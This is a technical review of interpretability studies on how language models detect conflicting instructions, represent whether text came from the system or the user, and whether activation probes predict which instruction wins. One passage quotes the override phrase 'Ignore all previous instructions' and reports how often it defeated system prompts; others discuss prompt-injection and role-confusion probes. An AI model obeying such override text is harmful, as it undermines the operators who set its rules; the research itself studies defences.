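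Every input contained a conflict, so "no conflict" describes a moment in the response, not an input. The probe also read tokens that the model had already written. If a model writes that the caption mentions a dog although the picture shows a cat, a probe at the end of that sentence may be recognising a sentence about a mismatch. Tang and colleagues have good evidence that a simple probe can follow conflicts through a long chain of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the model registers a disagreement before writing about it, which is the kind of signal Zhao and colleagues looked for. Because Tang and colleagues trained their probe on all three types of conflict, its scores don't show how well it would detect a fourth.

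### Where the comparison happens

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14 of 32. Tang and colleagues found the best separation at layer 20 in two models with 7 billion parameters and at layer 39 in one with 11 billion. These layer numbers aren't directly comparable, since the models have different depths and the probes read different tokens. But none of the peaks is in the earliest layers, where a probe that detected only the wording of the input would often succeed.

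A peak shows where a linear probe can best read a signal, but the model may have computed the signal earlier, because the residual stream carries information forward. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by also probing what each layer adds to the stream. After layer 14, those additions revealed much less about the conflict than the stream itself did, which suggests that later layers contribute little to the signal. Their probe for which source the answer would follow peaked at layer 16. They suggest that the model detects the conflict first and then decides which source to follow, but a two-layer gap between probes trained on different sets of prompts is weak evidence for that order.

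Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, located the layers where a misleading sentence changes a model's answer, without relying on a probe's accuracy. They showed medical models an image with a sentence that contradicted it, such as a chest X-ray with clear signs of pneumonia and the note "no cough reported". They then replaced one layer's output with its output from a run without the sentence, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. It moved back most over a broad band of layers, 12 to 17 in one model (Hulu-Med 4B) and 14 to 20 in another (InternVL3.5 4B). The sentence could change the answer in those layers even if the model never registered that the sentence and the image disagree.

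The most specific account of how a model compares two inputs comes from an experiment on fictional characters. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At the words about Bob, they could read both Bob's trait and Alice's from the model. It stored the two traits in nearly unrelated directions, which they call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

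This matches the earlier model that stores $s\,a + u\,b$ at a single token and still needs a nonlinear step to compute $su$. Each layer of a language model consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small nonlinear network that transforms each token's vector separately. An MLP could therefore compute $su$ once attention had brought $s$ and $u$ to the same token.

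Bogdan and Lindsey tested how a model detects conflicting traits, using 200 prompts that asked whether any neighbouring characters in a list had opposite traits, when none did. On the word "cool", they replaced the direction for "the previous character is tall" with the one for "the previous character is uncool". The model became more likely to answer yes when they made this change at the input to the MLPs, but not when they made it in the vectors that attention reads. They conclude that MLPs compute the conflict by combining the slots for the current and previous characters.

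The experiment has two limits for present purposes. The prompt asked for opposite traits and gave examples before the list began, so the model had a reason to make the comparison. Whether it would compare traits nobody asked about is a separate matter. The prior-entity slot also mostly holds the character immediately before the current one, while a system prompt may be thousands of words away from the user's request. (The first character in a list was an exception and stayed readable deep into the text, which is at least suggestive for a system prompt.)

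They also found that the model uses the prior-entity slot for some questions and ignores it for others. Changing what the slot held about Alice had almost no effect on whether the model reported that somebody in the list was tall, even though a probe could read Alice's trait there. Similarly, a probe could find a presence signal for instructions that the model ignores for some questions.

### Instructions that conflict and instructions that don't

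A limited search found no published probe trained to separate conflicting pairs of instructions from compatible ones. The most similar probes are the presence probes for prompt injections described earlier. Their clean prompts contain no injected command, so they may detect that an email contains a command, whether or not it conflicts with anything.

Balp-Straffon's group and the paper *Who is In Charge?* (2025) both probed activations under instruction conflicts, but every label records an outcome. In *Who is In Charge?* the labels are that the model follows the higher-ranked constraint, the lower-ranked one, or neither. Such probes can't reveal a presence signal, however accurate they are. To see why, give the earlier model of the JSON prompts a presence signal, stored along some direction $c$:

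$$h = h_0 + s\,a + u\,b + su\,c.$$

In every conflicting prompt $su = -1$ and $u = -s$, so the activations become

$$h = (h_0 - c) + s\,(a - b).$$

The presence signal is now part of the constant. It is identical whether the system side or the user wins, so it cancels out of the difference in means, and logistic regression absorbs it into the offset. The probe would score exactly the same if $c$ were zero. Running it on compatible prompts afterwards doesn't help, because nothing in its training determined how it should respond to them. In a real model, the strength of the signal might vary from prompt to prompt and be related to the outcome. An outcome probe could then pick up some of the signal, but nobody could tell that from its score.

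None of the control prompts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote contains two compatible demands, so they don't provide the missing comparison either. A probe trained with such pairs as controls might well find a representation of the conflict, since some of Gemma-3-27B's responses mentioned the contradiction.

The closest experiment to conflicting instructions may be one on conflicting examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small open models worked examples and asked them to infer the rule, which in one task was an arithmetic operation. They then changed one example to follow a different operation, such as multiplication where the others used addition. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. In 81% of the cases where Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one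 on this task, it had used the rule from the changed example.

Jiao and colleagues trained probes to recognise each rule, and in corrupted prompts the probes detected both rules in the early-to-middle layers. When they converted each layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word, the model's preference for a rule appeared only in the late layers. In the last layer they report, corrupting one example lowered the correct rule's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.22.

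They call these stages conflict creation and conflict resolution. But the probes show only that the model encodes both rules, which is evidence for $s\,a$ and $u\,b$ but not for $su\,c$. The late layers could weigh the two rules against each other without the model registering that the rules are incompatible. A model might handle a request for JSON and a request for prose in the same way, with each pushing the response toward its own format and the stronger one determining the result.

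### Whether facts and commands need the same comparison

To detect either conflicting instructions or contradictory facts, a model has to bring two pieces of information together at one token and combine them nonlinearly. The MLPs that Bogdan and Lindsey identified could in principle do this for either, but the two problems otherwise differ.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model has to recall one side of the conflict from memory before it can compare anything. Two conflicting commands are both in the context, so Yang and colleagues' passages are a closer match. But statements contradict each other if they can't both be true, while commands conflict if no response satisfies both, which depends on the task. For example, "Answer in one word" is compatible with "name the largest planet" but conflicts with "name all the planets". The model would have to work out what a good response looks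 like before it could detect the conflict. By Yang and colleagues' definition, that would often make the conflict implicit, the kind on which their probes did worst.

Instructions can also expire. If a user asks for JSON and three messages later asks for prose, she has probably changed her mind, and the model should write prose. The nearest equivalent among factual conflicts is the temporal type, where each claim is true at its own date. But if a developer has set a rule that every response must be JSON, the rule is meant to last for the whole conversation, and the user's later request for prose conflicts with it. No study of factual conflicts requires a model to distinguish a standing rule from a passing request.

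Training also puts less pressure on a model to register conflicts between instructions than conflicts between passages. A model has to compare two passages to say which is right, but it can often respond acceptably to conflicting commands by following whichever one has more influence on its output, so training may never have forced it to compare them. The pressure is stronger on models trained on an instruction hierarchy, which have to treat conflicting and aligned instructions differently. These models seem most likely to have a signal that marks the presence of a conflict between instructions.

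Researchers could partly settle this by training a probe on contradicting and agreeing passages, with the same number of passages in both, and testing it on conflicting and compatible pairs of instructions. Success would be strong evidence of a shared signal. If the probe failed, they would need to train a second one on the instructions themselves to check whether the signal for conflicting instructions lies along another direction.

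## Whether models represent who gave an instruction

Even after detecting a conflict between two instructions, a model can't apply the instruction hierarchy without distinguishing the developer's instruction from the user's. The input always includes this information, in markers that label each message's role. Researchers have tested whether models use it by observing which instruction the models obey and, more recently, by looking in their activations for a signal of each instruction's source.

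### Social cues and the system role

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible demands that a program can check, such as writing in English and writing in French. One demand went into the system prompt and the other into the user's message along with the task. When there was no conflict, six models obeyed a demand 75% to 91% of the time. In conflicts, they satisfied the system prompt's demand in only 10% to 46% of responses on average.

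The team then moved both demands into the user's message and attributed them to sources of different status. A CEO required one and an intern the other, *Nature* recommended one and a personal blog the other, or 90% of surveyed experts backed one and a minority the other. The table shows how often three models followed the higher-status source, among responses that satisfied exactly one demand.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
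|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social framing had a stronger effect than the system role in every model. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from their huge pretraining dataset, but learn the system and user roles only in later, lighter training.

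Each demand took each side equally often, so a model that ignored status and position would score 50%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4o mini deferred to the CEO, Qwen was barely affected by who the CEO was, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the majority swayed all three models. Most of Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0% must therefore come from removing something that worked against the system prompt, not from deference to the CEO.

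Position is one possible explanation, since the system prompt always comes first and the user's demand sits next to the task. Order also mattered in at least one of the social framings. In the 2025 edition of *Control Illusion*, Claude obeyed the majority in 75.6% of all responses with the demands in one order and 30.8% in the other. Order had smaller or inconsistent effects in the other framings and models.

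### Separating position, role and label

Sending a rule as a system prompt puts it first, gives it the system role, and usually labels it as somebody's policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these three things separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. They wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the field names in a data file. The instructions could come from an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output or a saved note. They ran 14 open models from three families (Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss), with the Qwen models run both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. Code scored nearly 1.9 million replies, and the rates below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

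The order of the instructions had a large effect, and its direction depended on whether they shared a message. When a user's instruction and a saved note were in one message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time. When the same two lines were in separate messages, the first won 23% to 63% of the time. Comparing two demands in one message with two demands split between system and user messages therefore changes the message boundary as well as the role. This applies to the columns of the table above, although Geng's team balanced the order within the social framings.

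To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues put an operator's instruction in either the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or a user message, with the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment," in both. The instruction came either before or after the one it conflicted with. The results for two models show how much the model families differ.

| How the operator's instruction arrived | Qwen3-14B, no written reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
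|---|---|---|
| First, system role | 9.0% | 74.9% |
| First, labelled user message | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| Last, system role | 50.9% | 87.6% |
| Last, labelled user message | 68.0% | 54.2% |

In the last two rows, only the role changes, while the wording and order stay fixed. In gpt-oss-120b, the system role made the instruction about 33 percentage points more likely to win. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system over developer over user messages, and the increase is good behavioural evidence that the model tracks the role and uses it. In Qwen3-14B, the system role made the instruction less likely to win in both positions.

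Part of that penalty may come from the chat format. In tasks that involve calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction sent first did worse in the system role in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. But all three families' formats write the descriptions of available tools into the system or developer message, so using the system role also places the instruction right beside them. In formatting tasks, which offer no tools, none of the 26 configurations showed a clear drop, and the role changed the Qwen 3 models' results by less than four points in either direction. Most studies of activations use formatting conflicts, so a researcher who probes a Qwen 3 model on them is probably studying a model whose choices barely depend on the role.

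The gpt-oss result has limits. Both gpt-oss models often took no action, and when those replies count as losses, the operator's instruction sent first won 51% of conflicts on the larger model and 35% on the smaller. Embedding the instruction in a realistic system prompt of about 200 words also lowered its win rate by 15 to 30 points. The differences between model families could come from training, the chat format or both.

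None of this shows whether a model that ignores the role fails to represent it. The role could be readable in the model's activations without influencing the answer.

### Outcome probes under four framings

*Who is In Charge?* builds on *Control Illusion*. Its author, Siqi Zeng, looked for the same contrast in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng expanded the earlier set to 120,000 prompts, with 30 variations of each of five kinds of demand (language, word count, sentence count, which keywords to include, and how often to use one). Every conflict appeared in four framings: system against user, CEO against intern, *Nature* against a blog, and majority against minority. As before, both demands in the three social framings were in the user's message.

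For each framing, Zeng trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the response would follow the primary (higher-ranked) demand, the secondary one, or neither. Each layer had separate probes for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. Probe performance rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. The AUROC exceeded 0.89 in every framing. Zeng concludes that the choice of which demand to follow is made in the early layers, and that it is encoded earlier and more strongly when the system and user conflict than in the social framings.

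The figure of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because of how the three classes were combined. Zeng used micro-averaging, which pools every pairing of a prompt with a class and asks whether the correct pairings score above the incorrect ones. Suppose a model follows the secondary demand in 70% of prompts, neither in 20% and the primary in 10%, and suppose a useless probe gives every prompt the same three scores, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. That probe knows nothing about any individual prompt, but its micro-averaged AUROC is

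$$0.7 \times 0.925 + 0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.225 = 0.80.$$

Each product is a class's frequency multiplied by the chance that a correct pairing from that class outranks a random incorrect one, counting ties as half. The percentages are invented, but the real labels were also unbalanced, and Zeng gives this as the reason for choosing the measure. The baseline for these probes is therefore well above 0.5, but calculating it requires the class frequencies.

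The paper also reports no metadata baseline, meaning a classifier that knows only the kind of demand and which side made it. Such a classifier could predict many outcomes, because models prefer some demands to others even when neither has priority. Geng's team found that all six models preferred more sentences to fewer and leaned towards leaving keywords out, and that the Llama model of the same size strongly preferred long answers to short ones. The probes could also be using these preferences to predict outcomes, without any information about who outranks whom.

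### Whether formal and social authority use separate directions

Zeng then compared the probes' weights across framings, using the MLP output at layer 12. For the classes "follows the primary demand" and "follows the secondary demand", the weights from the three social framings resembled one another, but their cosine similarity with the weights from the system–user framing was about zero or slightly negative. This grouping was much weaker for the class "follows neither". Zeng takes this as evidence that Llama represents conflicts between formal roles and conflicts between social ranks in separate subspaces, which would fit the finding that it treats them differently.

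The similarity among the social probes shows that the method can find shared directions when they exist. But the social framings shared a layout as well as a theme, since all of them put both demands in one user message. Only the system–user framing split the demands between two messages. Laddha's team found that this split alone can reverse which of two instructions wins, so the probes may have separated one-message conflicts from two-message conflicts, regardless of authority.

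A control would put the CEO's and the intern's demands in separate messages and two unattributed demands in one message. If the near-zero similarity followed the layout, the claim about authority would fail. Testing each probe on the other framings would also be more informative than comparing weights, because Mehrafarin and Konstas found that a classifier's weights can shift when its training questions change.

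Even then, the probes would predict only which side wins, and would leave open whether Llama has a source signal.

### How much each instruction pushes the next word

Zeng's second method measures how strongly each demand affects the first word of the response. Before a model picks a token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can work out how much a particular head, reading a particular earlier token, adds directly to the score of the token the model chose. This is logit attribution. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and an earlier token $t$,

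$$\mathrm{LA}_t^{(l,h)} = \left\langle w_y,\; \mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)}[p,t]\; V_t^{(l,h)}\, W_O^{(l,h)} \right\rangle.$$

Here $p$ is the last position in the prompt, $\mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)}[p,t]$ is how much attention the head pays to $t$ from there, $V_t^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)}$ is the vector the head copies from $t$, and $w_y$ is the direction in activations that raises the score of the chosen token $y$. Adding this up over all layers and heads, and over the tokens of the primary demand, gives $C_A$. The same sum over the secondary demand gives $C_B$. The shares are

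$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}, \qquad S_B = \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}.$$

They sum to 1, but one can be negative if the two demands push the score in opposite directions. Zeng interprets opposite signs as the model detecting a conflict and reports two framings.

| Framing | $S_A \ge S_B$ | Opposite signs | $S_A > 0$ and $S_B < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52% | 25.61% | 10.92% |
| Majority against minority | 71.01% | 16.42% | 71.74% |

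The paper describes every column as a percentage of all prompts, which can't be right for the last column. In the second row, that column would mean 71.74% of prompts have a particular pair of opposite signs, but only 16.42% have opposite signs at all. The first row has the same problem, because every prompt in its last column also belongs in its first, yet the last figure is larger. The last column's figures make sense as percentages of the opposite-sign prompts. On that reading, the primary demand came out ahead in about 2.8% of all system–user prompts and 11.8% of all majority–minority prompts.

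Zeng interprets the results to mean that Llama detects system–user conflicts more often but resolves them reliably only when a majority is involved. The behavioural results agree with the claim about resolution, though a share of one token's score measures obedience only indirectly. When instructions conflict over word count, for example, obedience depends on the length of the whole response, and the first word may be the same whichever instruction the model follows.

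The first half is doubtful, because opposite signs don't require the model to detect anything. If a demand for JSON raises the score of an opening brace and a demand for prose lowers it, the signs will be opposite even in a model that stores both requests and never compares them, like the one without a presence signal in the JSON example. The method can also miss a real conflict, since two conflicting demands may both favour starting with "The". It also counts only what attention heads copy directly from the demands to the last position, which leaves out the MLPs, where Bogdan and Lindsey found the comparison between opposite traits.

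The shares have another problem when $C_A + C_B$ is negative. If the primary demand adds 2 to the score and the secondary subtracts 1, then $S_A = 2$ and $S_B = -1$. If the primary subtracts 2 and the secondary adds 1, the shares are the same, even though the primary demand now works against the word the model wrote. The last column therefore shows which demand changed the score more, whether it raised or lowered it.

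Zeng's steering experiment, which strengthened instruction-following without favouring the system prompt, doesn't settle whether Llama represents the source of an instruction either.

### Looking for the source directly

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a source signal by giving 25 open models the same words in different roles. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions that contained no instructions. Each text appeared as a system message, as a user message, and as an earlier message of the assistant, which is the model's own role. They measured the distance $D$ between a layer's activations for each pair of versions and computed

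$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2},$$

where the letters stand for assistant, user and system. A small value means that the model sets its own messages apart and treats the other two roles alike. A layer qualified if this ratio was smaller than the matching ratios for the user and system roles in at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth.

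In several models this signal affects behaviour. When asked who had written a message, seven of the thirteen correctly claimed their own messages, and none of the other twelve models did. In six of the seven, the team overwrote a few directions per layer with the values from the user version. Those six stopped claiming the messages as their own but could still report the last number in the text.

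The distinction between system and user, on which the instruction hierarchy depends, was much weaker. Li and colleagues found that moving text from the user role to the system role changed the model's predictions only about one to three times as much as changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the system and user versions also shrank by half between the first third of the message and the last, while the difference between the model's own messages and everyone else's hardly shrank.

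If even a small difference points in the same direction for every text, a linear probe could use it to separate system from user messages perfectly, and a later layer could use it too. A model might also represent the source of a command more strongly than the source of a description, which contains nothing to obey. But the result fits the system role's weak effect on formatting conflicts in Qwen 3.

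### Tags and style

The signal that a probe finds may also depend on how a text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical copies of web passages in the markers for five roles (system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning) and trained "role probes" to identify the role. Since the wording was the same in every class, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

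Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to ordinary conversations. The probes classified text written in the style of a model's reasoning as reasoning whether it had the correct markers, no markers, or even the markers for a user's message. The researchers conclude that models encode the style of a role and its marker as the same feature, and that style dominates when the two conflict.

The probes are good evidence that the representations of the marker and style overlap, because they were not trained on differences in style. They are weaker evidence that the marker has no separate representation. Web text seldom sounds like a model reasoning, so training on it did not steer the probes away from a direction that also responds to style. Probes trained on text where style and marker vary independently might find a direction that follows the marker alone. Li's team found that gpt-oss-20b recognised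 its own messages when given neutral texts in different roles, while Ye's team found that style overrode the markers in the same model. This suggests that the model uses the markers when the style is uninformative and otherwise relies on style.

In experiments on conflicting instructions, the system prompt usually sounds like a policy and the user's message like a request. A probe trained on these prompts to identify an instruction's source could learn the tone instead and still perform well.

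### Role separation through training or architecture

A model trained to respect roles may not learn to recognise them. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) identified two shortcuts that a model can learn instead. If the training data always pairs a role with the same kind of task, the model can learn to recognise the task. It can also learn to prioritise text near the start of the input, because system prompts come first. Either shortcut would look like role separation in tests that kept the usual arrangement, but would fail when an instruction appeared somewhere unusual. In gpt-oss-120b, the system role had a large advantage when the instruction came last, and the wording was the same in both roles, so neither shortcut easily explains the result.

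Li's comparison of Qwen models also points to training. Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, do not. Li's team suspects that the mark forms when developers train a model to act as an agent, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything it reads, but they haven't compared a model before and after such training. The mark may also depend on incidental formatting. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When the team removed the block and the model answered without reasoning, the number of layers that marked its own messages fell from all 64 to 9, and the probability that it claimed those messages as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

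In a standard model, a word starts with the same vector whoever wrote it, and attention has to carry the role from the marker at the start of the message to every word that follows. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture by adding a learned vector to each input token to indicate the kind of message it belongs to. Every word then carries source information from the first layer, however long the message is and whatever it sounds like. Later layers still have to learn to use this information when instructions conflict, and a source signal can go unused, as it did in the six models that marked their own messages without recognising them.

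## Whether activations predict which instruction wins

Even if a model doesn't use its source signal, its activations may indicate, before it writes anything, whether its response will follow the system prompt or the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to find this outcome signal. They also measured how often each side wins and how much the system role affects this. Interpreting the probes requires those measurements, since a probe can score well just by learning the model's usual behavior.

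### How often the system prompt wins

The 41 pairs of demands concern language, formatting, word choice, tone, sentence structure and content. Some are all-or-nothing, such as opening with "Hello" or with "Greetings". Others are matters of degree, such as using long or short sentences. For those, a program scores each response from 0 to 1, and the team chose a cutoff for each pair and each model. They preferred cutoffs that few responses to conflicting prompts scored near, which makes the labels less ambiguous.

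Every pair appeared in four conditions:

| Condition | System prompt | User's message | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one demand | the task | 4,100 |
| B | no demand | one demand and the task | 4,100 |
| C | one demand | the opposing demand and the task | 102,500 |
| D | no demand | both demands and the task | 4,100 |

Conditions A and B check that a model can meet each demand when nothing opposes it. Condition C gives the System Compliance Rate, the share of responses that meet the system prompt's demand and not the user's, averaged over both ways of assigning the demands. Responses that meet both demands or neither lower the rate, so a rate of 0.10 doesn't mean that the other 90% met only the user's demand.

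A demand in the system prompt might win or lose because of its position and not its role. Condition D is the control for this. Let $D_{\text{first}}$ be the rate at which the first demand wins when both are in the user's message. The System Authority Delta is

$$\mathrm{SAD} = \mathrm{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}} - D_{\text{first}},$$

where $\mathrm{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}}$ is the System Compliance Rate on the conflict prompts that state the demands without added emphasis.

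Llama-3.1-8B has a System Compliance Rate of 0.10 and a System Authority Delta of $-0.29$. The paper reports the delta without the two rates it is calculated from. Since a rate can't be negative, the first demand must win at least 29% of the time when both demands are in the user's message (condition D). If the compliance rate for unemphasised prompts is close to the overall 0.10, the first demand wins about 39% of the time in condition D, and moving it into the system prompt lowers that to about 10%.

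The eight models fall into three groups:

| Group | Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy-respecting | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| No clear effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Anti-hierarchy | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the tendency to follow the system prompt grows with model size. But Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the eight models, is among the least likely to follow it, so size alone doesn't make a model follow the instruction hierarchy.

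The groups also react differently to wording. When the user's message opened with "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B's rate of following it stayed high under all 25 combinations of system and user wording. Adding language to the system prompt that described it as locked and absolute raised gpt-oss-20b's rate by 27 percentage points over the plain wording but made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B.

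The measure can't establish that the Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B take the system role as a reason to disobey, as the label "anti-hierarchy" suggests. Conditions C and D differ both in the role of the first demand and in whether a message boundary separates it from the second. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the boundary alone lowered the first line's score by 20 to 61 points. A drop of that size could account for all three negative values even if the system role had no effect, though this is only a possibility because Laddha's team tested different models. For gpt-oss-20b, which was in both studies, the boundary probably works against the system prompt, so $+0.20$ may well understate the role's effect. A version of condition D with the demands in two consecutive user messages would remove the ambiguity.

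### The outcome probes

Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for their main probing study because it very rarely follows the system prompt. They randomly discarded cases where the user's instruction won until the two outcomes were equally common, then fitted all three kinds of linear probe to each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. They repeated the study on a second anti-hierarchy model, Qwen2.5-7B, and on gpt-oss-20b. The table compares the best balanced accuracy for each kind of probe with the metadata baseline.

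| Model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Metadata baseline | Token for the mass-mean peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | last of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 | last of the response |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | first of the response |

The Llama peaks came at layer 14 for the difference in means, layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the mass-mean probe. When the team shuffled the labels and refitted in three separate runs, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. That is the expected result if the test prompts were new, but it would also occur if some were near-copies of training prompts. For logistic regression, the team split the data into five parts balanced by outcome, which doesn't keep rewordings of one task together. Shuffling gives independent labels to two rewordings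 that share a true label, so the shuffled score would be 0.5 even if their resemblance raised the real score.

The difference in means did no better than the metadata baseline in any of the three models. Only probes that also correct for how the numbers in a vector vary together beat it. The three methods found very different directions. In Llama, the average absolute cosine between the difference in means and the mass-mean direction was 0.022, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The three probes aren't equivalent as classifiers either, since one scores 0.81 and another 0.97, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call them classification-equivalent.

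Only Llama's peak comes from before the response begins, so the 20-point and 16-point gains of Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b over their metadata baselines are weaker evidence of prediction than Llama's 17-point gain. The problem is smaller for gpt-oss-20b because it usually writes some reasoning before it answers, though its first generated token could still reveal a few outcomes directly, such as when a reply has to open with "Hello" or "Greetings".

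### Whether the baseline is strong enough

The 17-point gain depends on how good the metadata classifier is. That classifier adds up a separate contribution from each surface feature, so it can't capture an effect specific to a particular pair in a particular direction.

Suppose a model always prefers JSON to prose and Spanish to English, whoever asks. The benchmark lists JSON first in its pair and Spanish second. When the first-listed demand is in the system prompt, the model follows the system prompt on format but not on language. Swapping the demands reverses both results. The pair and the direction together determine every outcome, but the classifier has only one weight for direction, which would have to be positive for one pair and negative for the other, so the classifier would score 0.5. A linear probe has the same problem with the four JSON and prose prompts.

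Real models do have such preferences, as Geng and colleagues found for longer responses over shorter ones. The baseline of 0.80 presumably captures part of the effect, because its single weight can reflect preferences that line up with the listed order. A baseline with a separate term for each of the 82 combinations of pair and direction would capture the rest, and the 17-point gap would probably shrink.

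The team trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b at several tokens, including the last token of the system prompt, and tested each probe at every token. Accuracy stayed high whenever the training and test tokens were the same, apparently including at the end of the system prompt, before the model has read the user's message. This suggests that a probe can predict the outcome from the system prompt's demand alone. Every demand in the benchmark has a fixed opponent, so a probe that can read one demand can usually infer the other and how that conflict tends to end.

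Probes trained at the end of the system prompt scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at later tokens, and probes trained at later tokens did equally badly at the end of the system prompt. This is unsurprising if the probes at the end of the system prompt detect what it demands. The results still show that no single direction, from the end of the system prompt onwards, indicates which instruction is likely to win, so a monitor would need a separate probe for each position.

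### Whether there is a general "system wins" direction

The most important test of whether a signal is general is whether it transfers between kinds of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this in the two replication models by training a mass-mean probe on one category of demand, such as formatting, and testing it on the others.

| Model | Same category, mean | Other categories, mean | Other categories, range |
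|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39–0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.67 |

A pooled probe can reach 0.95 in a model where transfer averages 0.50. Let $o$ be $+1$ when the system side wins and $-1$ when the user side wins, and suppose a conflict of category $k$ produces the activations

$$h = m + o\,(g + d_k).$$

Here $g$ is a "system wins" direction common to all categories, $d_k$ belongs to category $k$ alone, and all these directions are perpendicular. If $g$ is zero, a probe trained on category $j$ has weights $d_j$. On category $k$ it computes $d_j \cdot m$ whatever the outcome, so it scores 0.5. A probe trained on all the categories can use the sum of the $d_k$ as its weights. It then computes a constant plus $o\lVert d_k\rVert^2$, and this second term always has the right sign. This pooled probe is a sum of separate detectors, one of which might respond to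 "this reply will be JSON, as the system prompt asked" and another to "this reply will be in Spanish, as the system prompt asked". If $g$ is not zero, a probe trained on category $j$ computes a constant plus $o\lVert g\rVert^2$ on the other categories, so it transfers.

On this reading, Qwen2.5-7B has no general direction that a mass-mean probe can find, and gpt-oss-20b has at most a weak one. That fits the training of gpt-oss, since such a direction is more useful in a model trained to rank roles. But the difference between 0.50 and 0.56 is too small to be strong evidence, especially when individual scores vary by twenty points or more.

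There are two reasons for caution about the negative result. First, the probes averaged only 0.68 and 0.65 within a single category, so they had learned little that could transfer. The drop from 0.95 may mean that the pooled probe relies heavily on telling categories apart, or it may only reflect smaller training sets, which make it harder to estimate the probe's millions of covariances. Second, the mass-mean probe's noise correction can itself fail on a new kind of conflict. Repeating the transfer test with difference-in-means probes would take little compute, and if they also failed, the case against a general direction would be much stronger.

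Other work reports more general signals. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* describes linear probes that detect whether a model is carrying out its original task or an injected instruction. The signal held up across attack templates, injected payloads and two established benchmarks. *Hidden Commitment* gave Qwen 0.8B two documents that supported incompatible answers, and found a direction whose sign tracks which document the answer uses. A test on Gemma 3 1B found a similar readout. In both cases every prompt poses nearly the same choice, whereas the 41 pairs differ in what counts as following the instruction. There may be a general direction for choosing between two sources that doesn't determine whether a model answers in JSON or prose.

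When the user's instruction wins, the probe predicts that it will, so Llama's activations and output agree. The accuracy scores give no evidence that Llama internally favors the system prompt in these cases. They therefore don't support the interpretation by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who see their Llama result as a sign of internal arbitration that can be readable "even when it loses at the output layer". "Arbitration" also implies that the model weighs the two instructions against each other, which probes trained only on conflicting prompts can't show.

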